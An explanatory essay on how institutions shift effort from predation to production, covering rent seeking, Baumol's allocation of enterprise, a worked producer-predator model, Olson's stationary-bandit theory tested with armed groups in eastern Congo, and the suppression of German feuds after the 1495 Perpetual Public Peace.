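# Institutions that turn competition from predation into production

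## When taking pays better than making

People and organisations can get richer in two broad ways, production and predation. Production means making something, or trading for it on terms the other side accepts. Predation means taking or diverting what others have produced, by force, by fraud, by getting control of the rules, or by controlling the order in which things happen. A militia at a roadblock practises predation, and so does a firm that gets a friendly judge to hand it a rival's factory. Every society has had some of both. Whether able and ambitious people choose production or predation depends a good deal on institutions, meaning a society's rules and the bodies that enforce them. Economists, historians and political scientists have spent decades studying how some places came to have institutions under which making pays better than taking.

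A property right is a claim to use a thing, keep what it yields, exclude others from it, and sell it or pass it on, backed by someone who will enforce the claim. Enforcement is impartial when its outcome depends on what people did, not on who they are. A farmer with a valid deed may find it worth little if a neighbour is the governor's cousin. The rule of law is a broader condition in which the rules are public and known beforehand, they bind the people who govern as well as everyone else, and courts that neither side controls settle disputes.

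In this literature, rent means income above what is needed to keep a person or an asset in its present use. The encyclopedia entry *Rent Seeking* draws the usual distinction: seeking such income in markets is called profit seeking and creates value, while seeking it in politics uses up resources to move existing wealth around. That distinction is a little too neat, since a swindler works in markets and a government can build a useful road, so how the income arises matters more than where. Some competition is also hard to classify as either making or taking, notably contests over rank, such as the race for speed among stock traders, where one side's gain is another's loss and the spending cancels out.

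### What predation costs

Theft appears to move wealth around without reducing society's total. The victim's loss can be ruinous, but the thief's gain roughly offsets it, except for anything broken along the way. *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner, 1974) gives the example of a thief who carries three radios out of a house and drops one.

Posner, drawing on earlier work by the economist Gordon Tullock, argues that the larger loss is the effort people make to win or prevent a transfer. Thieves and lock makers could both spend their time on something else. Posner applied the point to monopolies. If many firms compete for a monopoly, each keeps spending until the last dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, and under his assumptions their total spending equals the full value of the monopoly. The competition to become the monopolist has then already used up what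 looks like a transfer from customers to the monopolist.

Somali piracy provides an unusually clean measurement of the losses predation causes. In *The welfare cost of lawlessness*, Besley, Fetzer and Mueller (2015) studied contracts for chartering dry bulk ships, which carry cargoes such as grain and iron ore. They found that the jump in pirate attacks in 2008 raised shipping costs by 8% to 12% on routes whose shortest path exposed ships to the pirates. The pirates collected about $120 million, while everyone else lost more than $630 million, or over five dollars for each dollar the pirates got. Most of the extra cost was for insurance and security, according to a 2012 draft of the paper. The draft also reports that after 2008, chartering a ship through the Gulf of Aden was around 14% cheaper in the months when the weather hampers pirates in small boats. This seasonal pattern did not exist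 before, and an unrelated change in world shipping would be unlikely to produce it.

A tax on shipping could have raised the same $120 million far more cheaply, because nobody would have had to arm each vessel against the tax collector. Separate defence is also wasteful because a guard who sends a thief to the next farm protects one farm without making the village safer. *Producers and Predators (1998)*, a set of theoretical models in which people choose between the two occupations, finds that the social cost of predation depends fundamentally on whether producers make decisions about guarding individually or collectively. Besley and Mueller (2016), in *Predation, Protection and Productivity*, combined a model with World Bank surveys of businesses in 142 countries and estimated that firms lose substantial output by moving labour from production to protection.

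People also produce less when they expect to lose what they make. This loss is the hardest to see, because records of theft leave out crops that were never planted. An experiment in Kenya studied it by reducing farmers' fear of theft. Between 2018 and 2020, according to J-PAL's *Farmers and the fear of crime*, researchers worked with 585 farmers in 76 villages and offered some of them trained, subsidised watchmen. The offers were made at random, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike. Dyer (2023), in *The fruits (and vegetables) of crime*, reports that farmers with the offer were 14 percentage points more likely to grow a crop for the first time, or on more land, because of better security. They also spent their time differently, and their yields rose.

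### Baumol and the direction of enterprise

Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, argued that economies stagnate mostly because of where entrepreneurs put their effort, rather than because they lack entrepreneurs, as people often say. He defined entrepreneurs as people who are ingenious in finding ways to add to their own wealth, power and prestige, which doesn't require them to be useful. Such people are always around, but he thought the direction of their effort varies much more than their number. It depends heavily on what he called the rules of the game, the relative rewards that a society attaches to different ways of getting ahead. He argued that these rules differ greatly between times and places, that enterprising people change direction when the rules do, and that the direction they take has a large effect on how much an economy invents and how widely its inventions spread.

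Ancient Rome is his first case. Romans had no objection to wealth, but a man of standing could respectably get it only from land, lending, or politics. Politics could be very lucrative. Cicero, whom historians regard as an honest governor, came home from Cilicia with legitimate profits of 2.2 million sesterces, more than three times the yearly income he once said a life of luxury required. Trade and industry fell largely to freed slaves, who carried the stigma of slavery for life. By the first century BC the Romans had the water mill, a greater source of power than any other in antiquity, but historians find no general use of it until the fifth or sixth century AD.

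In the High Middle Ages the water mill spread over the countryside of France and southern England. By the early fourteenth century 68 mills were working along less than a mile of the Seine in Paris. Mills ground grain, sawed timber, crushed olives and drove the bellows of blast furnaces. The rewards for investment had also changed. Towns had won protection from arbitrary taxes and confiscation, and the Cistercian monks, who built many mills, had exemptions from tolls and tithes that let them keep more of what an investment earned. But mill owners also went to court to stop their neighbours from grinding with animals or by hand, and some of them won. The same owner could engage in both production and predation, as one would expect from Baumol's thesis.

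Baumol wrote that his examples suggest his second proposition without proving it. He relied on historians' work and noted that historians dispute many of the episodes. The best-known rival explanation for the idle Roman mills is that slaves made them unnecessary. Baumol replied that slaves cost money to keep and that a landlord who wanted to get richer would have put them to better use. He did not deny that the number of entrepreneurs changes, or that new rules bring different people forward. He claimed that the rules vary more than the number of entrepreneurs, and that governments can change the rules. A government does not know how to instil a spirit of initiative, but it can examine what its laws on property, taxes and litigation reward.

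Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny later found some support for this in a companion study on the allocation of talent. Countries where more students took engineering grew faster, and countries where more took law grew slower. This is a crude test, because lawyers also write and enforce the contracts that producers depend on. A country with bad rules might also have both slow growth and many law students without the students doing any harm.

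### Why predation feeds on itself

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) argued in *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?* that predation can become more attractive relative to production as more people take it up, a property they call increasing returns. If predation worked like most trades, it would limit its own spread, because newcomers would leave fewer victims for each predator and some would return to honest work. They gave several reasons why it may not. Some kinds of taking have a fixed cost, such as setting up a legal code, after which each further lawsuit costs little. Predation also creates demand for defence, which draws still more people out of production. Finally, each thief is less likely to be caught when the police have many others to pursue.

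In their model of a simple farming economy, this produces two possible equilibria, one with no predation and one in which predators crowd each other and drive incomes down to subsistence. The second is stable, so it "will not be affected by minor improvements of property rights". They also thought that predation by officials is especially damaging to new ideas, because innovators need permits and licences more than established firms do, and have neither lobbies nor spare cash for bribes. The argument is short and theoretical, with illustrations from places such as Peru and post-communist Russia. It shows that such a trap can exist, but not whether a particular poor country is in one.

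### A model with numbers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, everyone in a large population is either a producer or a predator, and *x* is the share of predators. A producer makes 10. A predator makes nothing and raids two people picked at random. Raids succeed only against producers, since predators have nothing worth taking. A successful raid takes 4 and destroys 3, so the victim loses 7.

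With two raids per predator, each person faces 2*x* raids on average. A producer therefore expects to lose 7 × 2*x*, which leaves 10 − 14*x*. Each raid hits a producer with probability 1 − *x*, so a predator expects to gain 2 × 4 × (1 − *x*), or 8 − 8*x*. These formulas hold until the predator share reaches five sevenths, when producers have nothing left.

Suppose that the better-paid way of life spreads. People may switch to it deliberately or copy a prosperous neighbour, or the worse-paid may fail to survive. The fitness of a strategy, a term from biology, here means how fast it spreads for any of these reasons. Predators' payoff exceeds producers' by 6*x* − 2, which is negative when *x* is below one third and positive when it is above. A society that starts with 30% predators therefore drifts towards having none, while one that starts with 36% drifts towards having more, even if the people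 and the technology of theft are the same.

As predators become more numerous, their income falls, but producers' income falls faster, by 14 for each unit of *x* against 8 for predators. Which activity spreads depends only on which pays more. In this example, producers' income falls faster only because predators destroy things. If they destroyed nothing, producers would get 10 − 8*x* and would always earn 2 more than predators. Murphy and his co-authors reach a similar tipping point in other ways, so it does not depend on this one assumption.

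With a third of the population raiding, average income in the example is about 5.3 instead of 10. Of the missing 4.7, about 3.3 is what the raiders would have made had they worked, and 1.3 is breakage. Goods that only changed hands don't affect the total. The example understates the damage because it leaves out fear. Unlike the Kenyan farmers, its producers keep making 10 however often they are robbed.

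With enforcement, guards foil half of the raids on producers and fine the foiled raider 2, and each producer pays a tax of 2 to support them. A producer now gets 8 − 7*x*. A raid on a producer brings 4 half of the time and costs 2 the other half, an average gain of 1, so a predator gets 2 − 2*x*. Production pays better however many people are predators. If the guards foil only a fifth of raids, with the same fine and tax, producers get 8 − 11.2*x* and predators get 5.6 − 5.6*x*, and predation spreads again once it passes about 43%.

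| Share of predators | No enforcement: producer / predator | Half of raids foiled: producer / predator | One fifth foiled: producer / predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 / 8 | 8 / 2 | 8 / 5.6 |
| 20% | 7.2 / 6.4 | 6.6 / 1.6 | 5.8 / 4.5 |
| 40% | 4.4 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 1.2 | 3.5 / 3.4 |
| 60% | 1.6 / 3.2 | 3.8 / 0.8 | 1.3 / 2.2 |

So weak enforcement helps a society that is mostly honest but does almost nothing for one that is already overrun. With these numbers, the guards must foil more than three raids in seven for production to win whatever the initial share of predators. A tax that buys no protection is worse than having no guards at all. Producers then get 8 − 14*x* and predators get 8 − 8*x*, so predators do better as soon as there are any. The same calculation applies where the guards foil ordinary thieves but look away when the raider has the right friends. Those raiders profit from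 the start, however strict the guards are with everybody else, so impartiality matters as much as strength.

The model in *Predator or prey?* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2003) gives more detail where this one stops. Unlike animal predators and prey, its entrepreneurs come from a single pool and choose between running firms and extorting them. Past the tipping point, extortionists multiply until they outnumber the firms and get in each other's way, and the economy settles where both occupations pay equally badly. Everyone would gain if one extortionist switched to production, but the remaining extortionists would gain more than the producers, so someone else would soon switch to extortion (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2003, *Parasites*). A single large, public-spirited firm cannot change this by investing more, because part of what it adds attracts new extortionists.

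In the first of the two papers, a poor economy can escape the trap if new entrepreneurs arrive fast enough, because the market grows and production becomes more profitable than extortion. If each extortionist can demand only a small enough share, the trap never exists. But Mehlum and colleagues set the chance of punishment at zero and mostly leave law enforcement aside, whereas enforcement explains nearly all of the result in the example with the guards.

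### Who guards the producers

That example assumes the guards already exist, but somebody has to organise them, and any single producer would do best to enjoy the protection while the others pay the tax. Even if the producers solve that problem, guards strong enough to stop raiders could also raid the producers themselves.

The enforcer could raise the tax from 2 to almost 8 without giving producers a reason to switch to raiding, because when everyone produces and the guards foil half of all raids, a raider could expect no more than 2. Producers would then have swapped many small predators for a big one. The enforcer would lose nothing by taxing this heavily, since producers make 10 at any tax rate and there is no next year in which they might plant less. A next year would change the calculation. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a robber who settles in one place and keeps other robbers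 out has a reason to leave his victims enough to go on producing.

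## Armed groups that tax instead of looting: eastern Congo

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) offers a theory of why people can have good reason to prefer a warlord who robs them year after year to a bandit who soon leaves. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed the people in his territory heavily, as other warlords did, but he also used his army against bandits and defeated the sizeable force of one known as White Wolf. Most people under him apparently preferred him to the bandits. Economists have since tested parts of Olson's theory in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups have both looted villages and taxed them.

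### Roving and stationary bandits

Olson calls a robber who moves from place to place a roving bandit. He does not care whether his victims plant again, and he has no reason to leave them anything, because the next bandit would take it. The victims therefore produce little, so the bandits end up poor too.

Producers could organise their own guards, but as a group grows, its members are more tempted to leave this to others. Olson thought that a band of 50 or 100 people could overcome this temptation, because each family gets a noticeable share of the benefits of peace and can see whether the others are contributing. He wrote that nobody had ever found a large society that established order by agreement among its members.

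Olson thought that order usually came from a bandit who settled down. A stationary bandit monopolises theft in one place, which changes his incentives. He takes only part of what people make, because people who can keep the rest will make more. He drives off other thieves and forbids murder, since both would cost him taxes. He will even pay for public goods, such as a road that everyone can use, if they add enough to the income he taxes. Olson called such a stake in a society's total output an encompassing interest. He compared the ruler to a rancher who waters his cattle and keeps the wolves away for his own profit. The ruler also acts for profit, so he will raise taxes until a further rise would bring in less.

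### How much a ruler takes

Olson and the economist Martin McGuire turned the argument into a mathematical model in 1996. In a simple version, a country's income is 100(1 − *t*), where *t* is the tax rate. People produce less as the rate rises, and nothing at 100%. An autocrat who lives entirely on taxes collects 100*t*(1 − *t*), which is largest when *t* is 50%. National income is then 50, and he takes 25 of it.

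If the autocrat raised the rate by one more point, he would take an extra 0.5 from an income of 50. But income would also fall by 1, and he would lose half of that, or 0.5, so he would gain nothing. A ruler stops taking more when the last dollar he takes reduces national income by one dollar divided by his share of that income. With a share of one half, that is two dollars. The same rule limits what rulers spend on public goods. This autocrat would refuse to spend a dollar that added $1.50 to national income, because he would get back only 75 cents.

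A ruling group may also earn wages and profits in the market. If *F* is its share of market income, it receives the tax revenue plus a fraction *F* of what is left after tax, or 100(1 − *t*)[*t* + *F*(1 − *t*)] in total. The group's total income is largest when *t* = (1 − 2*F*) / (2(1 − *F*)).

| Ruling group's share of market income (*F*) | Tax rate it chooses | National income | Tax revenue | Left after tax |
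|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.10 | 44% | 56 | 25 | 31 |
| 0.25 | 33% | 67 | 22 | 44 |
| 0.40 | 17% | 83 | 14 | 69 |
| 0.50 or more | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The tax in this table is only what the rulers take for themselves, and any tax for public goods would be extra. A group that earns a quarter of market income chooses a rate of 33%, and one that earns half or more takes nothing, because it would lose more as a producer than it gained as a tax collector. Olson and McGuire concluded that a majority governing in its own interest will redistribute less to itself than an autocrat would.

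By the same reasoning, small interest groups have little incentive to limit the harm they do to the economy. Olson reckoned that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity. Under the reciprocal rule, it has reason to keep seeking favours until each dollar it wins costs the country at least a hundred.

### Why a short tenure brings confiscation back

Now suppose the ruler may lose power, and that he could seize an asset worth 100 that yields him 5 a year in tax. If he values future money as much as present money, he gains more by seizing the asset when he expects to rule for less than 20 years, or when his chance of losing power in any year is above one in twenty. If he discounts the future at 3% a year, the threshold rises to about 31 years. A ruler who cares only about getting through the next year will take almost anything he can sell. Olson argued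 that such a ruler has the incentives of a roving bandit and therefore becomes one.

Even under a patient autocrat, people invest less than they would if their property were secure. He can promise never to confiscate anything, but no judge can hold him to it, and his subjects know that he may lose power or fall ill. Olson thought this helped explain why so many societies accepted hereditary monarchy, even though a king's son is very unlikely to be the best person for the job. A king who cares about his heir looks further ahead. But in war, a ruler who may lose a province has reason to strip it, even if he expects to keep ruling elsewhere.

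### Coltan, gold and the choice of what to tax

The government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo lost control of much of the country's east in the wars that began in 1996. The armed groups that moved in ranged from village self-defence militias to units of foreign-led rebel armies. Members of the national army also ran protection rackets and collected illegal taxes. Some groups came to resemble governments. One of them, the NDC-R, controlled 108 villages in 2017 and taxed 38,480 adults. It took a census in each village to collect a monthly poll tax, and it charged businesses 10% of their turnover, a rate it set to compete with the state's. It also had a legal system, an anthem, and monopolies on beer and cigarettes.

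The economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra studied when such groups settle down in a 2020 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*. A manuscript of the article, *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra 2018), describes how he built a yearly history of 239 villages and 411 nearby mining sites going back to 1995. His surveyors spent a week in each village. They trained local experts to reconstruct its history, interviewed six to eight households in private, and then confronted the experts with any discrepancies. The data still depend on people's memories of events that were sometimes more than a decade old.

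Sánchez de la Sierra treated two jumps in mineral prices as something close to an experiment, because armed groups in Congo had caused neither. In 2000 Sony announced a new PlayStation for Christmas. Its components used coltan, an ore mined in eastern Congo, and speculation pushed the price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. Gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors sought a safe place for their money, and by 2012 its price was up to six times higher than before. He used American prices in his estimates because fighting around the mines could have affected local ones.

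Coltan is easier to tax than gold. A coltan miner produces around 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry the ore out in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so a few armed men on the path can inspect each load and take a share. A gold miner finds between 0.1 and 10 grams a day, which he can hide in his clothes or swallow, so men at a roadblock will miss most of it.

When the price of coltan rose, armed groups established themselves at the coltan mines. A rise to about 2.7 times the earlier price (one unit on the logarithmic scale) made an armed group 7 percentage points more likely to hold a monopoly of violence at a mine. It also made groups about 6 points more likely to collect a customs tax on the ore, and about 6 points more likely to provide security there. The effect was concentrated at mines near an airstrip. This fits the explanation that the groups came to tax the ore, since traders fly coltan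 out and ore that cannot reach a plane yields little tax.

A similar rise in the gold price had no clear effect on whether groups controlled the gold mines, though they became somewhat more likely to charge miners a fee to enter. Groups went instead to the villages where miners' families lived and spent the money, on average ten hours' walk from the mines. The chance that an armed group controlled such a village rose by 12 percentage points, and the chance that one provided security there rose by 15. Groups also became more likely to tax food markets and to run a tax administration. When the coltan price rose, by contrast, groups dismantled some of their village administration, apparently because money was now easier to get at the mines.

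Armed groups seem to settle where they can collect the most, as Olson would expect, but the process was violent. In 2000 the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 in gold areas. The rise in the price of coltan gave groups a reason to protect the mines they held and their rivals a reason to seize them.

Whether villagers gained depended on which group had settled. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare with an index of cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village. The index was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia than with no settled group, and 0.32 higher under army units. Under external groups, most of which belonged to rebel armies led by other ethnic groups, it was no higher than with no settled group. Because armed groups may choose villages that are already doing well, he also compared villages before and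 after a peace agreement under which several groups withdrew. In this comparison, the estimated benefit of a militia was larger, at 0.71 standard deviations, and the effect of external groups was still indistinguishable from zero. The comparison is valid only if the agreement affected villages solely through the withdrawals, which is a strong assumption about the end of a war.

He attributes the difference to how much each kind of group cared about the population. The leading members of nearly all village militias shared the village chief's ethnicity. But army units had as few such ties as external groups, and their estimated effect was at least as good as the militias', so ethnicity cannot be the whole explanation.

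### When the army drove out the tax collectors

A military operation in 2009 came closer to testing Olson's argument about time than a price rise does, because a price rise makes a place worth keeping but also harder to keep. The FDLR, a group descended from the Rwandan forces that carried out the 1994 genocide, had been taxing most of the villages in Basile, a remote district of South Kivu, since 2005. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group collected poll taxes in 94% of its villages and tolls in 83%, and that it ran courts. The average household paid it about $65 a year. Attacks by any armed group were half as common there as in other villages. The chiefs of one area had asked the FDLR for protection, and it sent five or six fighters to each village in weekly shifts.

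In March 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations launched Operation Kimia II against the FDLR. About 22,000 Congolese and 8,000 UN soldiers faced at most 4,000 fighters, who withdrew into a nearby forest with little fighting. By 2011 the FDLR had lost 90% of its villages in Basile, but the army left many of them without a permanent garrison. Its soldiers could keep the FDLR from returning to collect taxes, but not from carrying out half-hour raids in the middle of the night.

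The fighters began to loot the villages they had once protected. Henn and colleagues compared the change in these villages with the change elsewhere and found that the chance of an FDLR attack in a given year rose by 24 percentage points, from a base of 7%. The annual risk of kidnapping rose by 24 points and that of rape by 18. The increase in attacks lasted four or five years, until the army had a firmer hold on the district and the fighters had dispersed to other provinces.

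Attacks to conquer territory did not increase, and those that villagers described as punishment rose by only 4 points, against 22 for pillage, so revenge or an attempt to win the territory back probably does not explain the pattern. The raiders kept away from villages where soldiers were stationed and used informers to find the richer households. Attacks by other armed groups did not rise. The timing of the operation also had little to do with conditions in Basile, because the Congolese government had agreed to it as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in a different province.

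Before 2009, the FDLR was already pillaging villages it did not control. The same organisation therefore behaved like a stationary bandit in some villages and a roving bandit in others, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the character of its fighters. Former members of armed groups gave much the same account in interviews for *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study. One said that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it".

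The Sun City agreement, which ended the Second Congo War, relied on negotiation instead of force. It gave rebel leaders positions in the army and the state in exchange for peace. Henn and colleagues found that it extended the government's control without a rise in violence in the affected villages. But other people learned from it that rebellion could lead to a good job. More armed groups formed, and former rebels kept their own chains of command inside the army and sometimes mutinied. The two policies, force and negotiation, applied to different groups at different times, so they can only be compared loosely.

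A stronger state does not always make armed groups more predatory. Lessing, Blattman and colleagues studied Medellín in Colombia, where a change of internal boundaries in 1987 left some blocks closer to state security forces than others. Gangs on the closer blocks came to govern more, mainly where they could earn the most from drugs. Gang leaders said they did this to protect their drug income, because an orderly and loyal neighbourhood attracts fewer police. These gangs had a business to protect and could stay where they were, unlike the FDLR, which could not stay in Basile because of the army.

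### Objections to Olson

At first sight, the model's prediction about democracies fits the data poorly. In *An Olsonian puzzle*, Eli Dourado compared government spending with an index of democracy in 162 countries. He estimated that in a country of average wealth, a completely autocratic government would spend about 24.5% of GDP and a completely democratic one about 37.5%. The gap remained when he used tax burdens instead of spending.

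Part of the gap may come from spending on public goods. The model predicts that a majority will take less for itself than an autocrat would but spend more on public goods, so total spending could be higher or lower. Olson also wrote that democracies need not redistribute less than dictatorships, because small parties and lobbies often have narrow interests. This makes the theory harder to test. Many autocrats may also want to tax more than they can. *No Taxation Without Administration* (Slantchev and Kravitz 2018) argues that rulers who faced no institutional limits often collected little because they did not know who owned what. The armed groups at the Congolese gold mines had the same problem.

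Boaz Moselle and Benjamin Polak argued in 2001 that a predatory state can leave people worse off than anarchy. The tax example shows one way this could happen. Disorganised bandits may miss a great deal, although Olson assumed that roving bandits take nearly everything. If they take only 30% of what people make, and people respond as they would to a 30% tax, income is 70 and the victims keep 49. They keep 25 under the autocrat, who never misses a payment. He would have to nearly double the country's productive capacity through order and public goods to make them as well off as they were under the bandits.

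The figures from Basile show that this is more than a theoretical worry. An average raid after 2009 took goods worth about $20 per household, and the army's informal taxes came to around $40 a year. Even a household in a village that the FDLR raided every year would have lost about $60 a year, slightly less than the $65 it used to pay in tax. Life got worse because of the violence, which these figures leave out. A group can therefore take more property from people and still do them less harm, although this was not quite a comparison with anarchy, since the army was there too.

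Others have questioned whether rulers want revenue at all. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?*, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that Stalin and Mao may have been maximising personal power, or something more idiosyncratic. Olson had a partial answer. He thought that most of the harm autocrats do to society came from their appetite for armies, prestige and territory, all of which cost money, and he noted that Stalin found ways to extract a larger share of output than other kinds of regime had managed. This argument fits a ruler who wants a bigger army better than one who would accept a poorer country in return for a firmer grip on it. A ruler's appetite for territory is also hard to reconcile with the peaceful king of the theory. Wilke, in *The Investment Theory of Wars*, added war to the model as an option and found that Olson and McGuire's results then hold only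 under certain conditions.

The most damaging criticism accepts that rulers are self-interested and calculating. Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, pointed out that roads, schools and trade also help a ruler's opponents to organise. Suppose that the autocrat who collects 25 a year faces a 5% chance of overthrow each year, and so expects 20 years in power and 500 in total. A free road would raise his revenue by a tenth but double the risk. He would then expect ten years at 27.5, or 275, so he should refuse it. If his yearly risk were already 60%, and the road raised it to 65%, he would come out slightly ahead by accepting. Here the more secure ruler blocks development, the reverse of what Olson's argument about tenure implies. A larger stake in the economy can also lead a ruler to block development, because it gives him more to lose. So can mineral wealth, which makes power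 more valuable and yields income without much public investment.

Robinson's cases include Rafael Trujillo, who came to control about 85% of the Dominican Republic's economy. This gave him a very encompassing interest, yet he avoided building roads to the villages. In Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, President Mobutu let the road network shrink from 90,000 miles at independence to 6,000. Ferdinand Marcos acquired interests in almost every industry in the Philippines. Income per head there was slightly above South Korea's when he took office in 1965, and a third of it by the time he fell in 1986. By contrast, the dictators who ruled South Korea and Taiwan during their rapid growth owned little of their economies and, as far as Robinson could find, had no plans to found a dynasty.

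Olson's defenders could reply that rulers like these expected to fall at any moment and were lucky to last. Robinson concedes that a dictator's time in power does not show how long he expected to stay, but answers that historians describe the Somozas in Nicaragua and the Duvaliers in Haiti as secure for most of their rule. But they may have been secure partly because they kept their countries poor and disorganised. Robinson also chose his cases to illustrate a mechanism, and a list of notorious dictators cannot show how often rulers behave this way. The villages of Basile do not show whether Olson or Robinson is right either, because an army from elsewhere could drive out the FDLR, but the group had little to fear from villagers who grew richer.

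## How European states ended feuds, private wars and duels

No state had ever controlled the German lands of the late Middle Ages, unlike the parts of eastern Congo where armed groups moved in after the state lost control. The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of central Europe, was a loose union of several hundred principalities, bishoprics, cities and knights' estates. Its elected king had no standing army and little tax revenue. A nobleman with a grievance could win a judgment in court and then find nobody to enforce it. He could also declare a feud, a private war against a named enemy. The law allowed this for most of the period before 1495, if he followed the rules.

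### A private war with rules

Foreigners saw German feuds simply as robbery. Zmora's *The struggle over the feud in early modern Germany* quotes a Roman cardinal who exclaimed that "all Germany is a gang of bandits". The Italian scholar Poggio Bracciolini wrote around 1440 that the Germans thought of a nobleman as someone who lived in the mountains and robbed travellers.

In *Land and Lordship* (1939), the Austrian historian Otto Brunner described the feud as a legal institution through which a man pursued a right by force when he could not get it otherwise. An imperial law of 1235 required injured men to go to a judge before they took revenge. The Golden Bull of 1356, the Empire's basic law, required three days' notice of an attack. This notice was a letter naming the enemy, and sending it protected the attacker's honour. Anyone who attacked without sending one was a common criminal.

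The rules of feuding governed how lords treated one another. They gave villagers much less protection, although a feud consisted largely of burning the enemy's villages, driving off cattle and seizing people for ransom. Sharp (2024), in *Putting the Violence Back in the Late Medieval German Feud*, argues that the historians who followed Brunner presented a sanitised picture of this violence.

Zmora points out in *Reputation as a common source of cooperation and violent conflict* that most feuds among nobles broke out between people who were closely related and depended on each other, so a noble tended to attack the people whose goodwill he needed most. Zmora attributes both the cooperation and the violence to reputation. Neighbours and cousins had the most occasions to test whether a man would defend a claim, and they also decided whether he was worth having as an ally.

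### Debt collection and extortion

The threat of a feud could make trade possible. Volckart (2004), in *The Economics of Feuding in Late Medieval Germany*, asks how people could make contracts that ran for years or involved someone far away. No ruler had a monopoly of force over a territory, and no body of merchant law could compel people to keep their word. Volckart argues that people could make believable promises because the other side could declare a feud if they broke them.

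In an example with invented numbers, a knight lends a count 1,000 florins. If the count defaulted, a feud would cost the count 1,200 in burned farms and lost rents, so he does better to repay. The count knows that the knight would spend 400 on a feud to recover 1,000. If the loan were only 300, the knight would lose money by fighting, but he might do so anyway to warn his other debtors. His reputation would then protect small loans too.

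Nobody impartial decided whether a claimed debt existed. A lord who could burn a village to recover a loan could also charge the village for leaving it alone. Sharp, in *The Late Medieval Feud as Entrepreneurial Endeavor*, treats feuding as a business that moved wealth from rural communities to nobles and urban elites through plunder, tribute and ransom. This is an extreme case of Baumol's point that enterprise can be destructive as well as productive.

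The case of the knight Götz von Berlichingen shows how hard it is to distinguish feuds that enforced a claim from feuds that extorted money. Götz took up the cause of a Stuttgart tailor who said that the city of Cologne had refused to pay him a prize of 100 florins from a shooting contest, and he seized merchants from Cologne to settle the matter. The tailor may well have had a good claim, but it also gave Götz a respectable reason to hold rich men to ransom. A feud tested which side could do more damage, so a just claim did little to help someone who could not inflict any.

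### The Perpetual Public Peace

Deutschlandmuseum's *No more robber barons* describes how princes and cities that wanted safer territories persuaded King Maximilian I to act. He issued the Perpetual Public Peace at an assembly in Worms on 7 August 1495. According to Baumbach's *Ewiger Landfrieden 1495*, rulers had announced similar restrictions on feuds several times since 1467, but these were the first to be made permanent.

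In 1495, Maximilian forbade everyone, whatever their rank, to declare a feud, rob, besiege or burn, or to feed and shelter anyone who did. People with a quarrel had to take it to court. The king and a small group of princes set up a new Imperial Chamber Court in Frankfurt to head the court system. German History in Documents and Images publishes the full text as *Imperial Reform (1495)*.

An offender fell under the imperial ban. Anyone could legally seize him and his goods, his fiefs went back to the lord who had granted them, and his allies' promises to help him became void. The king could not lift the ban without the injured party's consent. A victim who only suspected someone could summon him under safe conduct to swear his innocence, and a suspect who stayed away counted as guilty. Everyone in the neighbourhood had to help pursue a robber as though they had been robbed themselves.

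The Empire relied on others to enforce these rules. If an offender had a castle, the victim or the chief judge had to ask the yearly assembly of princes and estates to send help. Maximilian also announced a tax, the Common Penny, to pay for defence and public order. Someone with property worth 500 florins owed half a florin a year, or 0.1%, and people with more than 1,000 florins owed one florin plus whatever they chose to add. The tax failed, so the Empire had a court and a permanent law but no reliable income, and enforcement fell to princes, cities and the leagues they formed.

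Feuding went on for about seventy years. In 1512 Götz attacked a party of merchants from Nuremberg, and Maximilian put him under the ban. Two years later he paid 14,000 gulden to have it lifted. In 1522 Franz von Sickingen, a knight with a private army, attacked the Archbishop of Trier. The following year the Swabian League, an alliance of southern princes, cities and nobles, destroyed 23 castles belonging to Franconian knights and their associates. The last great feud was Wilhelm von Grumbach's with the bishops of Würzburg, which ended in 1567 when the Elector of Saxony besieged Gotha and had Grumbach executed.

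### Why feuding ended

One explanation for the decline of feuding is that moving to courts with powers of coercion can benefit everyone involved in disputes, including the people who used to feud. Broman and Vanberg (2022) make this argument using the Imperial Chamber Court as their case.

A small example shows why coercion matters. Two lords dispute land worth 100. If both arm, each spends 30 and has an even chance of winning, so each expects to net 20. If both go to court, each spends 5 and expects to net 45. If only one arms, he takes the land and nets 70, while the other loses the 5 he spent on court. Each lord is therefore better off arming, whatever the other does, unless he faces an expected penalty of more than 25. A court that could take fiefs worth 500 would reach that level by punishing only one offender in twenty. The severe penalties of 1495 make sense for a court that expected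 to catch few offenders.

This argument assumes that feuds cost the feuders money. If each lord can recover his 30 from merchants and peasants, each expects 50 from a feud and only 45 from the court. Both would then vote to keep feuding. So the more Sharp is right about plunder and ransom, the less the court's better service can explain why feuders turned to it.

Costlier warfare is another possible explanation for the end of feuding. A knight could raid a road with a few horsemen, but he needed somewhere safe to take his prisoners, and few knights could afford walls that withstood cannon. Sickingen died in 1523 after the artillery of three princes broke open his castle at Landstuhl. The timing fits less well, because the new ruler of Brandenburg had already used a great cannon against the castles of unruly nobles in 1414, more than eighty years before the ban on feuds. Guns made it possible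 to destroy a feuding knight, but only if a ruler was willing to use them against him.

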